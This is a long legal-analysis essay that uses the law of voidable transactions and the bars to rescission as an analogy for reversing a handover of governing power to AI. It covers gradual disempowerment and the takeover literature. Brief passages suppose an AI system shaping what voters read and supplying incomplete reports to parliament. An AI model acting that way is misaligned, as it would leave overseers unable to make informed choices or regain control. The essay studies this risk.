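# Bars to rescission and the irreversibility of handing power to AI

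## What is a voidable transaction, and can a handover of power to AI be compared to one?

Rescission is a remedy in private law for people who entered a transaction because of deceit, pressure or abuse of trust. It sets the transaction aside from the beginning, and each side returns what it received. The transaction stands until the wronged party acts, which is why lawyers call it voidable. Even someone who has proved the deceit may lose the right to rescind if they chose to keep the bargain once they knew the truth, if they waited too long, if the parties can no longer be put back where they began, or if an outsider has bought the property in good faith. Lawyers call these facts bars to rescission.

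If a society handed the power to govern itself to AI systems and later regretted it, it would face a similar problem of delay on a much larger scale. By then, the officials who used to do the work might have retired, and everyone else might have arranged their affairs around the new system. The law of rescission does not govern such a transfer, so the comparison is only an analogy, but the law has a long record of cases in which judges had to decide whether people could still undo a tainted transfer.

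### Valid, voidable and void

A valid transaction binds both sides, and neither can withdraw just because they regret it. A void transaction has no legal effect from the start, whatever anyone chooses. A voidable transaction is valid until the wronged party chooses to set it aside.

The English case of *Feret v Hill* (1854) shows that a voidable transaction has legal force until it is rescinded. A tenant told his landlord that he would use the premises as a perfumery, when he intended all along to keep a brothel. The landlord threw him out, and the tenant sued for wrongful ejectment and won. Swadling (2024) explains in *The Proprietary Consequences of Fraud* that the landlord had meant to grant a lease and had granted one, and the lie about its purpose did not stop it from taking effect. The landlord wrongly acted as though the lie had already destroyed the lease, when he should first have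 asked a court of equity to order the tenant to surrender it.

*Cundy v Lindsay* (1878) is the standard contrast. A fraudster called Blenkarn ordered handkerchiefs from Lindsay on credit, signing his name to look like "Blenkiron & Co", a respectable firm in the same London street. Lindsay sent the goods, but Blenkarn never paid for them and sold them to Cundy, who bought honestly. The House of Lords held that Lindsay had never contracted with Blenkarn, so Lindsay still owned the goods and Cundy was liable to Lindsay for them. If Blenkarn had traded under his own name and lied only about his intention to pay, the sale would have been voidable, and an honest buyer who bought the handkerchiefs before Lindsay rescinded would have kept them.

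So who bears the risk of delay depends on whether the sale is void or voidable. Delay is a greater risk to the victim of a voidable sale than to the owner under a void one.

Four grounds account for most voidable transactions. Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads the other party to agree, and it is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false or does not care whether it is true. Duress is an illegitimate threat that leaves the victim no practical choice. Undue influence is the abuse of a relationship of trust or ascendancy, as when a nun gave her property to the head of her sisterhood in *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Unconscionable dealing is taking advantage of someone's serious weakness to strike a grossly unfair bargain, as in *Clark v Malpas* (1862), where a poor and illiterate man sold his land. In all four, the victim consented, but something was wrong with how the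 other side obtained that consent.

### Rescission and termination

Lawyers also use the word "rescission" to mean termination, which is quite different, and this has caused a good deal of confusion. When one side breaks a contract badly enough, the other may terminate it. Termination affects only future obligations. Both sides are released from what they still had to do, what they have already done stands, and the injured side can claim damages for the breach.

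For much of a century, English judges confused rescinding a contract because of a flaw in its making with ending one because of a breach. In 1973 a couple named Johnson agreed to sell a property in Buckinghamshire. When the buyer didn't complete, they obtained a court order compelling her to do so, but their mortgage lenders then took possession and sold the property, which made the order useless. The Johnsons asked to end the contract and claim damages, but an 1879 decision had held that a seller could not "rescind" and also have damages. Lord Wilberforce overruled that decision in the House of Lords (*Johnson and another v Agnew*, Estates Gazette). He said the law treats a contract as never having existed if fraud tainted its making, whereas a sound contract ended for breach did exist and ends only for the future.

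The distinction can affect how much a party recovers. In *Howard-Jones v Tate* (2011), reported by Mondaq (2012), a trial judge compensated a buyer for the seller's breach by awarding him the whole purchase price on condition that he return the property, which is roughly what rescission would have given him. The Court of Appeal held that the buyer had no right to rescind, and that the judge had therefore measured his damages wrongly.

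A government that terminates its contract with an AI supplier stops paying and stops receiving the service from that day. Termination does not restore what the government gave up at the start unless the contract provides for its return.

### Who does the rescinding

English law developed in two sets of courts. The common law courts applied fairly rigid rules about title and money, while the courts of equity could order people to do things and attach conditions. The same judges now apply both bodies of law, but rescission still works differently in each.

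At common law the wronged party can rescind by its own act, without a court order, but only for fraud and possibly for duress. The best-known example is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Car & Universal Finance Company Ltd v Caldwell* (1963). In January 1960 Mr Caldwell sold his Jaguar for £975 to a man called Norris, who paid £10 in cash and the rest by cheque. The next morning Caldwell learned at the bank that the cheque was worthless. Norris and the car had disappeared. Caldwell went to the police at once and tried to trace the car with the help of the Automobile Association. Two days later a finance company bought it without knowing of the fraud.

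A party who rescinds must normally tell the other side, but the judges held that a swindler who has deliberately made himself impossible to find cannot insist on this. Caldwell had therefore ended the contract on the day he went to the police. Ownership returned to him then, so the finance company had bought the car from a seller who no longer owned it.

Equity also covers innocent misrepresentation, undue influence and unconscionable dealing, and it does not require the return of exactly what changed hands, but the court may set terms. The High Court of Australia's decision in *Alati v Kruger* (1955) illustrates such terms. Glen Kruger paid £700 for a fruit shop in Brisbane after the seller stated in the contract that its takings averaged £100 a week. Takings had not reached that figure in any of the previous nine weeks, and they were less than £45 in Kruger's first full week. He sued within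 a fortnight of taking over. By the time of judgment he had closed the failing shop and the landlords had taken back the premises, so he could return neither the stock nor the lease.

The judges still upheld the rescission. They ordered Kruger to return whatever fittings he still had and settled the rest in money. The seller had to repay the price with interest, minus the value of the stock, the value of the missing fittings, and a fair sum for Kruger's use of the property.

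Lawyers still disagree about whether rescission in equity is the act of the party or of the court. The High Court said that "Rescission for misrepresentation is always the act of the party himself", and that a court merely decides afterwards whether the act was valid. Swadling disagrees, arguing that only a court can reverse the transfer, and he would abolish the self-help rule at common law as well. His most persuasive reason is the practical one that somebody has to decide whether the victim has affirmed, whether outsiders have acquired rights and what each side must give back, and he does not see how the victim can do this alone. O'Sullivan, in *Rescission as a Self-Help Remedy* (2000), also finds the law in disarray, and attributes this mainly to confusion between the two lines of history.

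The objection is weaker in a case like Caldwell's, because all he had received was £10, a worthless cheque and a Hillman that Norris did not own. After years of performance on both sides, there would be much to adjust, and it is hard to see how anyone could do it without a court.

However, neither an announcement nor an order transfers anything by itself. In *Clark v Malpas*, the first judge only declared the sale void. The appeal judges replaced his declaration with an order that set the deed aside and required the buyer to convey the land back. The buyer still had to act, which with land means signing a deed.

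### The four bars

The usual list has four entries.

- Affirmation: the wronged party chooses, by words or conduct, to keep a transaction it could have rescinded.
- Laches: the wronged party delays so long that it would be unjust for a court of equity to grant relief.
- Impossibility of *restitutio in integrum*: nobody can put both parties back in their earlier positions, usually because the rescinding party cannot make counter-restitution, that is, give back what it received.
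- Third-party rights: an outsider, typically a good-faith purchaser who paid without notice of the wrong, has acquired rights that rescission would upset.

Tamblyn, in *Separating Rescission and Restitution*, argues that setting a contract aside is separate from handing things back, and that of the four bars only affirmation should properly prevent a contract from being set aside. He gives the example of someone who signed a contract under duress, received part of what it promised, and cannot give that part back. On the standard view this person cannot rescind, so they recover nothing and must keep performing and paying under a contract that everyone agrees the other side extorted.

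This is a strong point, and it would matter a good deal in disputes over long-running public services, because a government could then escape its future obligations under a bad bargain even if it could not undo what had already been done. But Tamblyn proposes it as a reform. He describes the received view as being that the bars do prevent rescission, and the cases above follow that view.

### What a handover is

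A handover is a transfer to AI systems of the power to make decisions that govern a society. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of power: power over people, which is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not; power to act, in particular to build a decent life; and humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A handover always involves some of the third kind, and usually some of the first.

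Bales writes mainly about AI systems that seize power, whereas a handover begins with people giving it. In an example he borrows, a basketball coach has considerable power over how the players train and who plays where, but holds it with their consent and uses it for their benefit. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. If consent matters this much, then it also matters how the coach obtained it. Under the law of voidable transactions, whether a sale or gift can be undone can likewise depend on how consent was obtained.

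*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control from the perspective of those who might lose it, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to set new goals later. It also stresses that control exists at different levels. A parliament may still set the rate of income tax every year while an AI system decides whom to assess, whom to pursue and whom to believe. Parliament still sets the goal, but it depends on the recipient of the transferred power (the AI system, its operator, or both) to achieve that goal or a different one next year.

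Power can be handed to AI by a deliberate grant, with a date, a document and someone who signed it. It can also pass through accumulated delegation, which has none of these and is the route behind what some researchers call gradual disempowerment. For example, one department lets software draft its decisions, another stops reading the drafts, a third does not replace the staff who leave, and at some point people are no longer making the decisions.

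Rescission needs a transaction to set aside, so the comparison suits a deliberate grant of power much better than accumulated delegation, which may involve no false statement and no wrongdoer. A court could perhaps set aside one tainted software contract out of two hundred, but the other 199 would remain. The two routes can also combine. A government may make a grant on a known day and then, over the following years, give up its capacity to resume control: the people, skills, records, legal authority and equipment with which humans could govern again.

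### An invented example

Suppose that in year 0 a country gives an AI system, run by a company, control of its electricity grid, tax collection and benefits payments. The government agrees because the company falsely assures it that government officials could resume the work at any time. The fee is 5 billion a year, and the fair value of the service is 4.5 billion.

The government discovers in year 4 that the statement was false. In year 5 parliament renews the payment anyway, and by then only 2,000 of the 50,000 officials who used to do the work remain. In year 6 the government tries to rescind.

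The ground for rescission would be misrepresentation, provided that the assurance described the arrangements as they stood in year 0 and was more than a hopeful promise. If the company knew that the assurance was false, or did not care whether it was true, the misrepresentation was fraudulent. The country's options are similar to those the High Court of Australia listed for Kruger when he found out about his fruit shop. The country could keep the arrangement and claim damages, either for breach, if the assurance was a term of the contract, or for fraud, if the misrepresentation was fraudulent. In Kruger's case, damages for fraud meant the difference between the price he paid and the fair value of what he got, which for the country comes to half a billion for each year of service. Either claim would leave the AI system running the grid, and only rescission would be meant to return control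 to the country.

### How far the comparison goes

A sale of land is the closest match to a handover of power, because in both the wronged party gives something up and wants it back. In *Tate v Williamson* (1866), a case Swadling collects, a seller sold land under undue influence. The court set the sale aside and ordered the buyer to convey the land back once the seller's side had repaid the price.

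| | *Tate v Williamson* | The invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives | The seller | The country, through its government |
| Who receives | The buyer | The company and the AI system it runs |
| What passes | Title to land | Control of the grid, taxes and benefits, together with the fee |
| What comes back | Title to the same land | The same control, and the fees paid |
| What the giver returns | The purchase money | The value of the service it has used |

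The comparison first weakens at the fourth row. Land is still there when the title returns, but a government can regain control of a tax system only if it has people who can run it. An order in the government's favour would restore its authority, but 48,000 of those people have gone and only 2,000 staff remain.

A deeper limit of the analogy is that humanity is not a contracting party. A government can sign a contract and be deceived by a supplier, but most of the people who would live under a handover sign nothing, some of them are not yet born, and nobody has authority to speak for the species. Chin and colleagues allow that a group can be in control if it has some way of deciding on its goals, but humanity as a whole barely has one. It is therefore unclear who would have relied on the false assurance, or who could choose between rescinding and keeping the bargain. The analogy is strongest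 for one country and one contract, and it weakens as the scale grows.

AI systems are not currently legal persons. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, traces many of the legal problems with AI partly to this fact in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). In a passage reproduced in Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted 'Legal Personality'?* (2025), the Commission lists the capacities that make up legal personality: owning property, holding rights and owing obligations, making contracts, and suing and being sued. An AI system has none of these capacities, so it cannot hold a voidable title, and no court can order it to convey anything back.

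In the invented example this matters little, since the company is a legal person and the government can sue it. It would matter much more if no company stood behind the system, or if the company no longer understood or directed it. The Commission raises legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical option" for the future, but doubts that current systems are advanced enough to warrant it. Others want to rule it out. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that a state representative was introducing a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that personhood for frontier AI systems would be both unjustified and disastrous.

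The third limit of the analogy is that governing power is not property. Property law protects a buyer's title even against a seller with good reasons for wanting the thing back. A legislature, however, can ordinarily repeal a delegation of power whether or not there was a misrepresentation, and no doctrine of affirmation or laches stops it. In that respect the country is far better placed than Kruger or Caldwell. The bars also exist partly to be fair to the other party, who may have spent money and made plans. A company that obtained control of a tax system by a false assurance probably does not deserve the same consideration when an entire population wants that control back.

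But repeal resembles termination because it changes who has authority from now on. If nobody is left who can run the grid, or if millions of households depend on payments that only the company's system can make, repeal faces the same practical difficulties that rescission would have faced in court. The bars of impossibility and third-party rights therefore describe real obstacles to repeal, even where they have no legal force. Affirmation and laches are less directly relevant. They concern what the giver did after learning the truth, and they matter for a government mainly because the obstacles can grow with each year it goes along with the arrangement.

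Rescission also relies on a court that is independent of the bargain and can compel the recipient to give things back. The judges in Caldwell's case did not depend on Norris, but the judges in the invented example depend on the company's system to collect the taxes that pay them and to supply electricity to their courtrooms.

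## When does going along with a handover count as accepting it?

In the invented example, parliament renewed the payment a year after the government learned that the company's assurance was false. If the renewal was an affirmation, the later attempt to rescind fails. To decide whether it was, an English judge would look at what the government knew at the time and whether its conduct showed that it had chosen to keep the arrangement.

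### The choice

The starting point is *Clough v London and North Western Railway Co* (1871), which *Election Defined* (Frey, 2026) recounts. A London piano company sold nine pianos to a man called Adams for £205. Adams paid £68 in cash, promised the rest within four months, and had the pianos sent to Clough, supposedly his shipping agent in Liverpool. The company then discovered that Adams had never intended to pay. Clough sued the railway for the pianos, and they were first claimed back for the company, on the ground of fraud, in a plea in that lawsuit. The judges held that this was soon enough.

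Mr Justice Mellor explained that a deceived party who knows of the fraud may have chosen to avoid the contract, chosen to keep it, or not yet chosen. Until it chooses, it can still do either, unless a third party has meanwhile acquired an interest in the property or the delay has affected even the wrongdoer's position. He added that a long silence is evidence that the party has chosen to keep the contract.

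So the deceived party has time to think, but the contract continues in the meantime. A government that spends a year deciding what to do has not accepted the deceit, but it still owes that year's fee.

### What the wronged party must know

A person can't choose between two courses without knowing that both are open. English courts did not settle whether this means knowing only the facts or also the law until *Peyman v Lanjani* (1985). An associate had impersonated Mr Lanjani, who spoke no English, so that the landlord's agent would let Lanjani take over a restaurant lease, and this made his title defective. Mr Peyman agreed to buy the lease from him. After learning of the impersonation, Peyman moved in and paid Lanjani £10,000. He found out that he could rescind only when he consulted new solicitors.

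The appeal judges allowed him to. Lord Justice May reasoned that an election binds the person who makes it even if the other side has not changed its position, so it would be unjust to hold someone to such a drastic choice if they did not know they had a choice.

The Court of Appeal's *URE Energy Limited v Notting Hill Genesis* (2025) took this rule about as far as it can go. URE, a start-up, supplied electricity to a housing association. If the association merged without URE's approval, URE could end the contract and collect half of its remaining value. The association merged in April 2018. URE's owner, Gary Ensor, knew about the merger and welcomed it because he expected it to bring more customers. He had skim-read the clause and thought it dealt with insolvency. URE kept supplying power and sending invoices for seven months. Then the relationship soured, a solicitor pointed out the clause,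 and URE gave notice two days later.

The judges awarded URE £3,946,861.56, although Lord Justice Males called the result "unmeritorious" on the facts. URE's conduct would clearly have affirmed the contract if Ensor had known of the right to terminate it. That right came from the contract itself, but the judges treated the rule that affirmation requires knowledge of the right as general, so it applies equally to rescission for deceit.

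Many lawyers think the rule is wrong. Kenneth Handley, an Australian judge, argued that it encourages perjury and rewards people who avoid taking advice. Lord Leggatt, then a trial judge, pointed out that the other side can hardly prove what someone knew when legal privilege protects the advice they received. The Court of Appeal found these criticisms powerful but was bound by the earlier decision. These criticisms seem weaker to me where the other side obtained the bargain by fraud, because I find it hard to see why a deceiver should gain from its victim's ignorance of the law.

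The rule also protects fewer parties than it seems to. Judges presume that a party with a lawyer knew its rights, and the party generally has to disclose the lawyer's advice to rebut that presumption. A party that deliberately avoids learning the truth is treated as knowing it. Even a party that is honestly ignorant can lose the right to rescind through estoppel, which applies when its words or conduct plainly implied that it would not enforce its rights and the other side relied on this to its detriment.

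### Conduct that shows a choice

People who have been deceived rarely write to say that they accept the deal anyway, so judges usually have to infer affirmation from conduct. In *Long v Lloyd* (1958), which Commercial Motor reported that June, a haulier paid £750 for a lorry after the seller had honestly but wrongly praised its condition. Two days later, serious faults appeared on a working trip. The buyer complained, and the seller offered to pay half the cost of a replacement dynamo. The buyer accepted the offer and sent the lorry to Middlesbrough, but it broke down on the way.

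The judges were willing to treat the first trip as a trial. But once the buyer knew about the faults, took the seller's offer and put the lorry back to work, he had accepted the lorry and could not get his money back. The decision is severe, given that it all happened within a few days. The judges also concentrated on what the buyer did, but since *Peyman* a court would have to ask whether he knew he could rescind.

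Continued use does not always amount to affirmation. In *Edwards v Ashik* (2014), a seller gave fraudulent answers to enquiries about a nightclub, and the buyer kept trading there after finding out. The trial judge thought this affirmed the purchase. According to Estates Gazette, the appeal judge disagreed because the buyer clearly intended to claim for fraud and was only waiting for the seller's response.

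A victim of fraud can lose more by making a new agreement than by continuing to use what they received. The Supreme Court of California warned in *Schmidt v. Mesmer* (1897) that a party who keeps a contract after discovering fraud, intending to sue for damages, must deal with the other side at arm's length. If that party asks for favours or makes a new agreement about the contract, it waives the fraud and loses the right to damages as well. English law is more lenient, since affirmation ends the right to rescind but leaves a claim for damages for deceit.

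### Pressure that has not ended

*North Ocean Shipping Co Ltd v Hyundai Construction Co Ltd* (*The Atlantic Baron*) concerned a price increase that a shipyard extracted by pressure. In April 1972 the yard agreed to build a tanker for a price payable in five instalments. After the first instalment the United States devalued the dollar, and the yard refused to deliver unless the owners paid ten per cent more. The owners feared losing a valuable charter with Shell, so on 28 June 1973 they agreed to pay, "without prejudice to our rights". They paid the increased instalments without protest and took delivery on 27 November 1974. They did not start a claim for the extra money until 30 July 1975.

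Mr Justice Mocatta held that the yard had used economic duress, so the agreement to pay more was voidable. The owners still lost because, once they had the ship and could safely protest, they waited eight months to do so. The judge looked at what they did, so it did not matter that they had never privately meant to accept the increase. The reservation in their 1973 message did not change the result either.

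Going along with a bargain is very weak evidence of accepting it while the pressure lasts, because the victim may be complying for the same reason it agreed. Courts therefore count only what the victim does once it is free of the pressure. Mr Justice Dyson had to consider when that happens in the High Court case *DSND Subsea Limited v Petroleum Geo Services ASA* (2000). PGS, which was developing a North Sea oil field, said its contractor DSND had forced it into a revised agreement on 25 September 1998. He found that there had been no duress, but added that PGS would have lost the right to rescind even if there had been.

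By late October a second vessel that could do the work was under contract, PGS had time to arrange others, and one of its managers had raised duress with its solicitor. In November PGS nevertheless wrote letters complaining that DSND had not kept to the revised agreement. It first objected to the agreement itself the following February. On this reasoning, PGS was free once it had a practical way to get the job done without DSND.

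### Confirmation in Germany and France

German and French lawyers call affirmation "confirmation". Under section 144 of the German Civil Code (BGB), a party who confirms a voidable transaction can no longer avoid it. The confirmation does not need to take the form required for the original transaction, so a buyer could informally confirm a land sale that needed a notary. German courts compensate by finding confirmation only where the conduct has no other reasonable explanation and the party knew or at least suspected that it could avoid the transaction.

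Article 1182 of the French Civil Code is stricter about documents, requiring a written confirmation to state both the obligation and its defect. Performing the contract also confirms it, if the party performs voluntarily and knows of the defect. In cases of duress, confirmation is possible only after the duress has ended.

If a similar rule applied to the year 5 renewal, any written confirmation would have to state that the country had relied on a false assurance that its officials could take the work back. A parliament would probably debate that statement before putting it in writing.

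### Why the choice is final: one power or two

A fraud victim who knows the truth and says "I'm keeping the contract" cannot rescind it the next day, even if the fraudster has done nothing in reliance on that statement. Lawyers disagree about why this choice is binding when a victim who tells the fraudster "I won't sue you" can normally still sue.

On the view that Frey calls orthodox, the wronged party has only one power, to rescind. "Affirmation" is just a label for the separate reasons why the party may no longer use it, such as a variation of the contract, an estoppel or a waiver. Frey replies that none of these fits the cases. A variation needs the other side's agreement and normally something in return, an estoppel needs reliance, and a waiver is only temporary. Judges don't require agreement, something in return or reliance for affirmation, and they treat it as permanent.

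He proposes instead that the wronged party has two powers, to rescind and to affirm, and that using either one destroys the other. Rescinding also destroys the contract, while affirming leaves it as it was. Affirmation is final because the power to rescind no longer exists.

Suppose a minister who knew everything relevant announced that the country was keeping the AI system. On the one-power view, the company would have to show something more, for instance that it had built a new data centre in reliance on the announcement. On the two-power view, the announcement could be enough if the minister had authority to make it.

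Frey's account fits the decided cases better, but it only partly explains why the law lets deceived people give up their own protection just by saying so. He tentatively answers that someone whose consent was defective should have a chance to validate the contract properly. But if affirmation is consent given a second time, it should be at least as free and well informed as the original consent should have been.

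### Does the year 5 renewal affirm?

The government knew the facts, and because governments have lawyers, a judge would presume it knew it could rescind. The renewal was deliberate and looks much like sending the lorry to Middlesbrough. If parliament renewed with the facts before it and without reserving any rights, I think the company wins on affirmation. The country could then only claim damages, and the Californian rule might bar that claim too.

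Other facts could change this answer. Ministers might have kept the discovery from parliament. In URE's case the judges could look at what one man knew because he ran the company, but no one person runs a state in that way. A court might hold the state to what its ministers knew, although a parliament that votes money in ignorance has not chosen anything in the ordinary sense. Or the company might have pressured parliament into renewing by threatening to switch the service off, or told a new lie, for example that it had since trained a reserve staff. The government could then try to rescind the renewal itself.

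The government could also have protected itself by renewing for a single year and stating that it was doing so only because it could not yet run the grid, and that it meant to rescind. A standard clause providing that delay waives no rights would have helped much less. URE's contract contained one, and the Court of Appeal said that it would not have covered seven months of active performance by a party that knew its rights. A specific reservation also has to be followed up, which the tanker's owners failed to do.

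### Using what one cannot do without

In year 5 the country had so few of its officials left that it could not have stopped using the system, whatever it thought of the company. Conduct counts as affirmation only if a choice to keep the bargain is the only possible explanation for it. A country that wanted to get out but could not stop would use the system in the same way, so a judge can infer very little from its daily use to run the grid and the benefits system.

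Being unable to stop undermines the country's use as evidence that it chose to accept the handover, even if nobody is to blame for that inability. The company's lawyer would answer that need is not duress, since an electricity supplier does not coerce its customers by being indispensable. That is correct, but the country is not alleging duress, and the issue here is only whether its use shows a choice.

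Political philosophers have had a version of this argument for centuries. John Locke held that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language has no real choice about leaving. He compared the labourer to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

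A government that cannot do without the system can still object publicly, refuse to extend the system to the courts or the police, and start training people to replace it. If it does none of this and hands over two more departments, that is much better evidence of acceptance than its continued use of the system, because it could have acted otherwise.

### Opponents and people not yet born

In the invented example, the contracting party is the state. If 52 per cent of the members of parliament vote to renew the contract, the state has affirmed it, and the other 48 per cent have no separate right to rescind. Otherwise a single dissenter could undo any public contract. In this narrow sense, the vote affirms the contract even for the people who opposed it.

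People who oppose a handover and lose the vote have not necessarily accepted it. They have reason to put up with losing largely because they might win the next vote, and that reason weakens if nobody would be left to do the AI's work if they won. The vote may also be compromised. In *Cook v Deeks* (1916), three company directors took a valuable contract for themselves and then used their majority as shareholders to approve what they had done. The Privy Council held that the vote was ineffective. A vote to keep an AI system would deserve similar suspicion if the system had influenced what the voters read.

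Family trusts often provide for people who do not exist yet, such as grandchildren who may be born later. The living beneficiaries cannot sign away the rights of the unborn ones. Under the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, an English court can agree to a change on their behalf, but only if it is satisfied that the change benefits them. No court has that role for a whole population, and the closest equivalent is Parliament, which only living people elect.

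Thomas Jefferson thought that one generation had no right to bind another. Writing to James Madison in 1789, he calculated from mortality tables that every law should lapse after 19 years. This is impractical as a general rule, since it would make it hard to borrow money or build a railway. But his argument is stronger against a handover than against a public debt. A generation that dislikes a debt it inherited still has a working government to renegotiate it. If an earlier parliament has let the ability to resume control disappear, the next one inherits the contract without the means to replace it.

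### Facts supplied by the recipient

Suppose that by year 5 the only detailed records of how the grid works are in the company's system. The government asks whether its remaining officials could take over, and parliament relies on a report that the system produces.

A victim can know enough to affirm even if the information came from the wrongdoer. If a fraudster confesses everything, what the victim does next may well be affirmation. Incomplete information is a bigger problem. In URE's case, the housing association told its suppliers about the merger and added that it was "business as usual". This was accurate about the invoices, but it gave Ensor no reason to look for a right to terminate. A report from the recipient could likewise be accurate but leave out how few people could restart the grid, or how long they would need.

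The presumption that a party with a lawyer knows its rights would also be less reliable. It makes sense if the lawyer is independent of the other side, but a judge would have much less reason to apply it if the government's lawyers used the recipient's system to research and draft their advice. People can affirm a handover based on what the recipient tells them, if that information is true and complete, but no one can be confident that they have affirmed it unless they had a separate way to check.

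### Long, contented use

There is a good case, though, that people can accept a handover by going along with it. Suppose the system runs well for thirty years. The grid fails less often than before, and benefits arrive on time. In year 4, every newspaper reports the truth about the original assurance. At each election, one party campaigns to take the work back and loses badly. It would be strange, and rather condescending, to tell these people that they have never really accepted the arrangement.

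Hume's own essay supports this. He observed that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation, so if nothing could cure a tainted origin, hardly any state would have authority today. It would also be unfair to let a party keep its right to rescind indefinitely, because it could enjoy the bargain while it was good and escape when it turned bad. URE did something close to this when it used a merger it had welcomed to get out of a contract that no longer suited it.

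I find this persuasive for the country as described, but its voters knew the truth and could presumably have taken the work back if the other party had won. If they could not have taken it back, thirty years of votes would be much harder to interpret, because people who know they cannot leave often come to accept staying. The country in the invented example is in this more doubtful position. It could not affirm the handover until it learned the truth, and by the following year it had lost nearly all the people it would have needed in order to refuse.

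## How long does the right to undo a handover last?

Suppose instead that parliament had not renewed the payment in year 5. The government learned the truth in year 4, commissioned reviews, argued about them, and told the company in year 6 that it was rescinding. Nothing it did in between looks like a choice to keep the arrangement, but it could still have lost the right to rescind through delay alone.

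Delay can end the right in different ways. It can be evidence of affirmation, as in Clough's case, or, even without affirmation, it can make relief unjust and so amount to laches. A limitation period is a fixed number of years, usually set by statute, after which the claim fails even if the delay harmed nobody, so the company has to prove little more than how much time has passed.

The time limit also depends on the remedy. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, an American treatise, explains that a deceived party who keeps the bargain and sues for damages need not hurry, because only the statute of limitations limits that claim. A party who wants to rescind, however, must act reasonably promptly after discovering the fraud. In the invented example, the claim for half a billion a year could easily last longer than the claim to get control back.

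### Laches

The usual test comes from *The Lindsay Petroleum Company v Hurd and Others* (1874), a Canadian appeal to the Privy Council. Lord Selborne said that laches, the rule that delay can defeat a claim, "is not an arbitrary or technical doctrine". Delay matters if the claimant's conduct amounts to giving up the remedy, or if the claimant's neglect has put the other party in a position where it would no longer be reasonable to enforce it. A judge should look mainly at the length of the delay and at what either side did in the meantime when deciding whether it is just to grant the remedy.

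There is therefore no standard period. Justia makes the same point in its summary of an 1894 United States Supreme Court decision, and adds that a claimant may be treated as knowing what reasonable diligence would have uncovered.

The kind of property also matters. According to *Sec 1708 Prejudice Resulting From Lapse Of Time*, part of another contract treatise, American courts have been quicker to find a delay unreasonable when the claim concerned oil or mining land, whose value fluctuates. A claimant could otherwise wait to see which way the price moves before deciding whether to rescind. Similarly, a government might delay rescinding until a rival offered a better AI system for half the fee, while the first company kept paying for upgrades.

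### *Allcard v Skinner*

The leading case on laches after undue influence is the nun's case, *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Allen (2022) sets out its history. Miss Allcard was 26 when her priest introduced her to an Anglican sisterhood in 1868, the year her wealthy father died. She joined in 1870, and the rules came to bind her to poverty and obedience. She could not seek outside advice without the consent of the Mother Superior, Miss Skinner. From 1871 she gave Skinner inherited money and railway stock, making most of the gifts by 1874.

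She left in 1879 and became a Roman Catholic. The Spectator reported that her first Catholic director talked her out of asking for the money back. Another woman later left the sisterhood and recovered her property, which seems to have changed Allcard's mind. In 1885 she claimed back gifts worth £10,171. The sisterhood had, with her approval, spent most of the money on its charitable work, so by the time of the appeal she was asking only for the railway stock Skinner still held.

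The appeal judges agreed that the gifts were originally voidable, although they found that Skinner had put no improper pressure on Allcard. But two of the three refused to return the stock. Lord Justice Lindley held that a donor must seek relief within a reasonable time after the influence has ended. Allcard had been free of it for about six years and had advisers during that time. He thought it was enough to bar her claim that she knew she might have rights and had decided not to look into them. Lord Justice Cotton dissented and would have returned the stock to her.

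The six years counted against Allcard because she had been free to act throughout that time, not because six years was a fixed limit. The judges did not count the years she spent in the sisterhood after making the gifts.

When someone inherits a claim, the previous holder's delay can count against them. In *Wright v Vanderplank* (1855), a daughter had given property to her father while she was still under his influence. After she died, her husband tried to undo the gift, nearly ten years after she had signed the deed. Laches barred his claim, partly because he had known all the circumstances before he married her. A later parliament could be in a similar position if it inherited a handover and a file showing that its predecessors had known about the deceit.

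### *Leaf v International Galleries*

In March 1944 Ernest Leaf paid International Galleries £85 for a picture of Salisbury Cathedral that both believed was by John Constable. Five years later he tried to auction it and learned that it wasn't a Constable. He asked to return the picture and get his money back.

The Court of Appeal refused rescission in 1950. Lord Justice Denning reasoned that a buyer who keeps goods for a reasonable time without rejecting them has accepted them, and can no longer return them even if the seller broke an important term. An innocent misrepresentation is less serious than such a breach, so the right to rescind for it could not last longer, and five years was far more than a reasonable time.

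This was hard on Leaf. He had complained once he knew the truth, and returning one picture would have restored both sides to their original positions. But the gallery had been honest, and the judges counted the time from the purchase.

Honest mistakes about a new technology are probably more common than lies. If the company in the invented example had sincerely believed that officials could resume the work, a judge who followed *Leaf* might hold that the country had run out of time to rescind at about the moment it discovered the problem. The country would reply that a five-year service contract is not much like a picture, because nobody can inspect a promise of reversibility the way a buyer can inspect a picture.

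### When time starts

For fraud, the time limit normally starts running when the victim discovers the truth. If it started earlier, a careful liar could escape by keeping the secret long enough. In *Armstrong v Jackson* (1917), which Williston quotes, an English judge said that a court would refuse rescission six years after the discovery, by analogy with the statute of limitations for ordinary claims. Laches can end the right sooner.

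"Discovery", though, can mean only actual knowledge, or it can also include what a reasonably careful person would have found out. The difference could be large for an assurance that officials can take the work back at any time, because the obvious way to check it is to hold a drill. Under the looser meaning, a government that went four years without a drill might be treated as having discovered the falsehood in year 1, when it should have checked.

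For duress and undue influence, time starts when the pressure or influence ends, which is why Allcard's six years began in 1879.

### The same facts under different rules

Section 124 of the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*) gives a party one year to avoid a transaction for fraud or threats, starting when the party discovers the fraud or the compulsion ends. The right expires at the latest ten years after the party consented, regardless of what the party knew.

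The French Civil Code has the same starting points but gives the victim five years, with a general cut-off at twenty. Under article 1183, once the cause of the defect has ended, the company could also write to the government and require it either to confirm the contract or to sue within six months.

Article 31 of the Swiss Code of Obligations (Swiss Confederation, *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*) treats a party as having ratified a contract if it does nothing for a year after discovering the fraud or after the duress ends.

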